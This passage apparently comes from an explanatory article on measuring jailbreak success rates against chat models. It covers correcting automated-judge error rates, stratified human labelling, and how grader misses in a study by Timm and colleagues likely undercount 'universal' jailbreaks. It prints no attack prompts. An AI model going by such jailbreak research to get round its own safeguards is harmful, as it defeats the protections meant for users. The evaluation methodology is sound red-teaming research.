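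The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 95% rather than 98%, the corrected rate would be 9.1%. If the judge flagged a smaller share of replies than its false-positive rate, the formula would give a negative number. The formula gives no result for a judge that never flags anything, because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

An alternative is to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. Suppose the judge in the example has graded 10,000 replies and flagged 1,000. People label 300 flagged replies and find 248 successes, then label 300 unflagged replies and find 18. The estimated success rate is 0.10 × 248/300 + 0.90 × 18/300, or about 13.7%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies. Labelling another 900 of them would cut the margin to about 1.3 points,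 whereas labelling every flagged reply would barely change it.

The labelled sample has to resemble the replies whose success rate it is used to correct. If the graders that Timm and colleagues used reported a success rate of 20%, correcting it with the error rates for biology would give 30.0%, and with those for cybersecurity 22.6%. Even these figures may be too low, because for the two chat models that were easiest to jailbreak, the team balanced the sample between replies graded as successes and replies graded as failures. If graded successes were less common among all attempts, the sample contained too few missed jailbreaks, and the true miss rate was higher than 23.6%.

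Missed successes matter more when a study sets a minimum success rate. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the test prompts in a subject. With their graders' average error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of prompts would have a measured success rate of about 73% and would not count. The published number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably too low.
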